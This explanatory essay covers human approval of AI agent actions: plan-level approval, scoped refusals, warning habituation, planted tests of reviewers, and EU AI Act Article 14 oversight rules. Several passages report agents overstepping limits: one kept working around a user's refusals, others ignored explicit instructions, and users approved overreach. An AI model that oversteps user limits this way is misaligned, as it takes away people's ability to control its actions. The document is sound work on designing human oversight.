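Users could approve a plan once instead of approving each step. They reject Claude's plans far more often than its commands, so they may read plans more closely. But *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that someone who approves a high-level plan can't catch an error in the details of a later action. A user might sensibly approve a plan to delete old branches and never see that the search pattern also matches "threshold-alerts".

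One compromise is to approve a plan with specific limits, such as which folders the agent may change and how much it may spend. The agent then asks again only if a step would exceed those limits or be hard to undo. The request has to come before the action because, according to the paper, asking after an irreversible action is only a notification.

Refusals need similar care, because a user may be rejecting a single action or a whole approach. One practitioner in *Let the Agent Do It?* refused several requests while an agent was debugging a program. The agent stopped asking but kept working, and the practitioner couldn't tell whether its new method respected the refusals. The study recommends letting users specify which kind of refusal they mean. For instance, an agent told only not to read a password file could still look for the password elsewhere, so the user may want to rule out any action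 that needs the password.

Software should enforce the broader refusal where it can. In 56 of the 290 reports in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, the model failed to follow an explicit instruction. Some of those instructions had dropped out of the model's working text during a long session. If a user tells an agent to leave the server alone, removing the agent's permission to change the server is safer than adding to its instructions.

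### Changing how requests look

Varying a warning's appearance slows habituation, but nobody knows for how long. In the phone experiment by Vance and colleagues, the benefit lasted all three weeks, but even among students who saw changing designs, the rejection rate for risky apps fell from 87% to 76%.

If the fall continued at that rate, after about nine weeks they would reach 55%, where the students with unchanging warnings ended. The fall might well slow before then, but only a longer trial could show this.

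Approval requests contain more facts than those phone warnings, so constantly changing the layout could make them harder to read. It would be better to keep the facts in the same order and vary only the border, colour or symbol. Vance and colleagues found that people may dismiss a serious warning that resembles a trivial one, so the most dangerous requests should also look different from the rest and require a different response. For example, the user might have to type the name of the server before deleting anything from it.

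### Why approval rates and satisfaction mislead

If most requests are harmless, the approval rate can't distinguish a careful user from an inattentive one. It is more useful when someone knows how often the agent is wrong. According to *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a reviewer who never overrides a machine with a known error rate isn't really reviewing its work.

That is too strict over a short period. If 1% of an agent's requests are wrong, there is a 61% chance that 50 requests contain no errors (0.99⁵⁰). Over 500 requests the chance falls below 1%, so a user who refuses none of them has almost certainly approved a wrong one.

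A company that chooses the request format its users find easiest may choose the least safe one. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, people who saw only a short description reported the lowest workload, 27 on a 100-point scale, but approved the largest number of dangerous requests. Those who saw the full four-part request reported a workload of 43 and approved fewer than half as many.

### Four better measures

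A company can learn more from four measures together:

| Measure | How to obtain it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Requests per hour | Count them for each user | Doesn't show whether the requests were useful |
| Share worth asking | Have an expert judge a random sample | Experts may disagree |
| Decision time | Record when the request appears and when the user answers | A slow answer may only mean that the user was away |
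| Catch rate on planted tests | Insert fake dangerous requests that can't do harm | Needs many tests, which must look real |

The number of requests per hour shows whether reviewers have time to review carefully. The median decision with the four-part request took 33 seconds, so 20 requests an hour would take 11 minutes and 100 would take 55. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends that if a competent reviewer wouldn't have enough time to decide, the action run within preset limits instead of waiting for approval.

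A request was worth making if a careful user with all the facts might reasonably have refused or changed the action. The expert judging this shouldn't know what the user chose or what happened afterwards, because a bad outcome makes a request look more necessary than it was. If only four of 100 sampled requests pass this test, the company should first remove some of the other 96, since better wording won't make them useful.

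Decision time can show that a user approved a request too quickly to have read it. The review *Harnessing the Challenges and Solutions to Improve Security Warnings* describes a study in which the time people spent on a repeated message fell from about 15 seconds to 2 within three exposures. Two seconds isn't enough to read the branch request above. But a user may recognise a familiar, harmless request that quickly, so a short decision time is a reason to look more closely and doesn't prove carelessness.

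Of the four, only planted tests directly measure whether users stop a dangerous action. A planted request must be harmless even if the user approves it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that a test becomes an incident if failing it changes a live system. It also recommends deciding in advance what result would show that the human check works. The author's approval queue failed such an audit, although the queue was designed to reserve certain decisions for people.

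Anthropic's study tested users safely by replacing only the text on the screen. A company could do the same in daily work, then immediately tell the user that the request was a test and show the real request. It should also count how many harmless requests users refuse, because someone who refuses everything would pass every test.

### The precedent in airport security

Airports have used planted tests for many years. Threat image projection software inserts an X-ray image of a weapon or bomb into the image of a real passenger's bag. The screening officer doesn't know which bags contain a false image. After the officer responds, or fails to, the software reveals the test and removes the false image so the officer can inspect the real bag.

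This gives supervisors a catch rate, which ordinary screening can't provide because nobody knows how many real weapons officers miss. The tests may also make officers more alert by making weapons seem less rare. In the earlier luggage example, 2 bags in 100 were dangerous, and an officer trying to minimise errors caught 17% of them. If the software adds weapons to eight of the harmless bags, 10 in 100 appear dangerous, and the same formula gives a catch rate of 46% for both real and false weapons.

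The officer would also stop about 18 in every 1,000 harmless bags, up from about two. Real weapons are far rarer than 2 in 100 at most airports, so the example shows how the tests could help but not how much they do.

The benefit disappears if officers can tell the tests from real threats. An inserted image may have odd edges or lie where no real object would fit, and officers may learn to recognise images they have seen before. They could then score well on the tests and still miss a carefully hidden real weapon. The catch rate also depends on how difficult the images are, so airports that use different images can't directly compare their results.

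Realistic tests are harder to design for AI agents, because the false request has to fit the agent's task. A request to delete a customer database would stand out while the agent was correcting spelling. Users may also resent the interruption, because they have other work to do, whereas inspecting bags is the officer's job. But a user who suspects a test still has good reason to refuse the request, because refusing is also right if the danger is real.

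### How many tests are enough?

A small number of tests measures the catch rate very imprecisely. If a user catches two of 20 planted requests, the best estimate is 10%, but the 95% interval runs from 1.2% to 31.7%. The user would have only a 2.5% chance of catching two or more if the true rate were at the lower limit, and the same chance of catching two or fewer if it were at the upper limit.

The result rules out a user who catches most dangers, but the user's true catch rate could be anywhere from almost zero to nearly a third. If the user caught 20 of 200 instead, the interval would narrow to about 6% to 15%.

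If a user sees 100 requests a day and one in 50 is a test, collecting 20 tests takes ten working days and collecting 200 takes about five months. By then the user's attention may have changed. An 80% chance of detecting a fall from 17% to 5%, like the one in Anthropic's study, would require roughly 100 tests in each period.

A company could reach these numbers sooner by combining results from many users. The combined results would show whether its approval requests work in general, but not whether a particular person reads them. The uncertainty would also be greater than the simple calculation gives, because several tests of one person provide less information about the group than the same number of tests spread across different people.

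### What an approval log proves

An approval log shows that someone clicked, but not whether they judged the action. When participants in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* had written rules, they personally approved most of the overreach that went ahead. A log would list each of those approvals as a person's decision.

A more useful record would include exactly what the user saw, how long they took, how many other requests they had answered that hour, and what the agent then did. An investigator could then tell whether the user ignored a clear warning or approved a vague one. The record would also help establish whether the employer had given the user more requests than anyone could read. Without these details, a company could use the log to blame the person who clicked for a system that made careful review impossible.

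*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* cites Green (2022), who compared research on how people use computers with 41 government policies that require human oversight. Green concluded that people generally can't perform the oversight these policies expect.

### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires that people can effectively oversee AI systems that the law classes as high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must enable overseers to stay alert to what the law calls automation bias, their own possible tendency to trust the system's output automatically or too much. Overseers must also be able to override the output and stop the system safely. The article sets no minimum catch rate and no limit on the number of approval requests.

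The AI Act leaves unclear how much providers must do about automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, see a considerable risk that providers will only notify overseers that the bias exists. They argue that the law should require measures that reduce it, because Article 14 demands effective oversight. They also note that Article 14 places the duty on providers, although the organisations that use the system control causes such as workload.

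Proving a breach would be difficult. They argue that a single bad decision rarely shows automation bias, so a court would probably rely on experts, who could check the time stamps of many decisions for signs of inattention. Even then, people may disagree about which decisions were wrong, for example about whether a hiring system treated applicants fairly.

Article 14 doesn't apply yet. The high-risk rules were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that postponed them came into force on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives two dates:

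- 2 December 2027 for high-risk systems listed in Annex III, which covers areas such as education and asylum
- 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in products that other EU safety laws regulate.

Many AI agents will fall outside both groups. An agent that only edits a programmer's files probably isn't high-risk, but one that helps decide university admissions probably is.

Providers also don't know exactly what will count as compliance. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note updated in October 2026, reports that only one of the technical standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, had appeared by then. The others were still in development.
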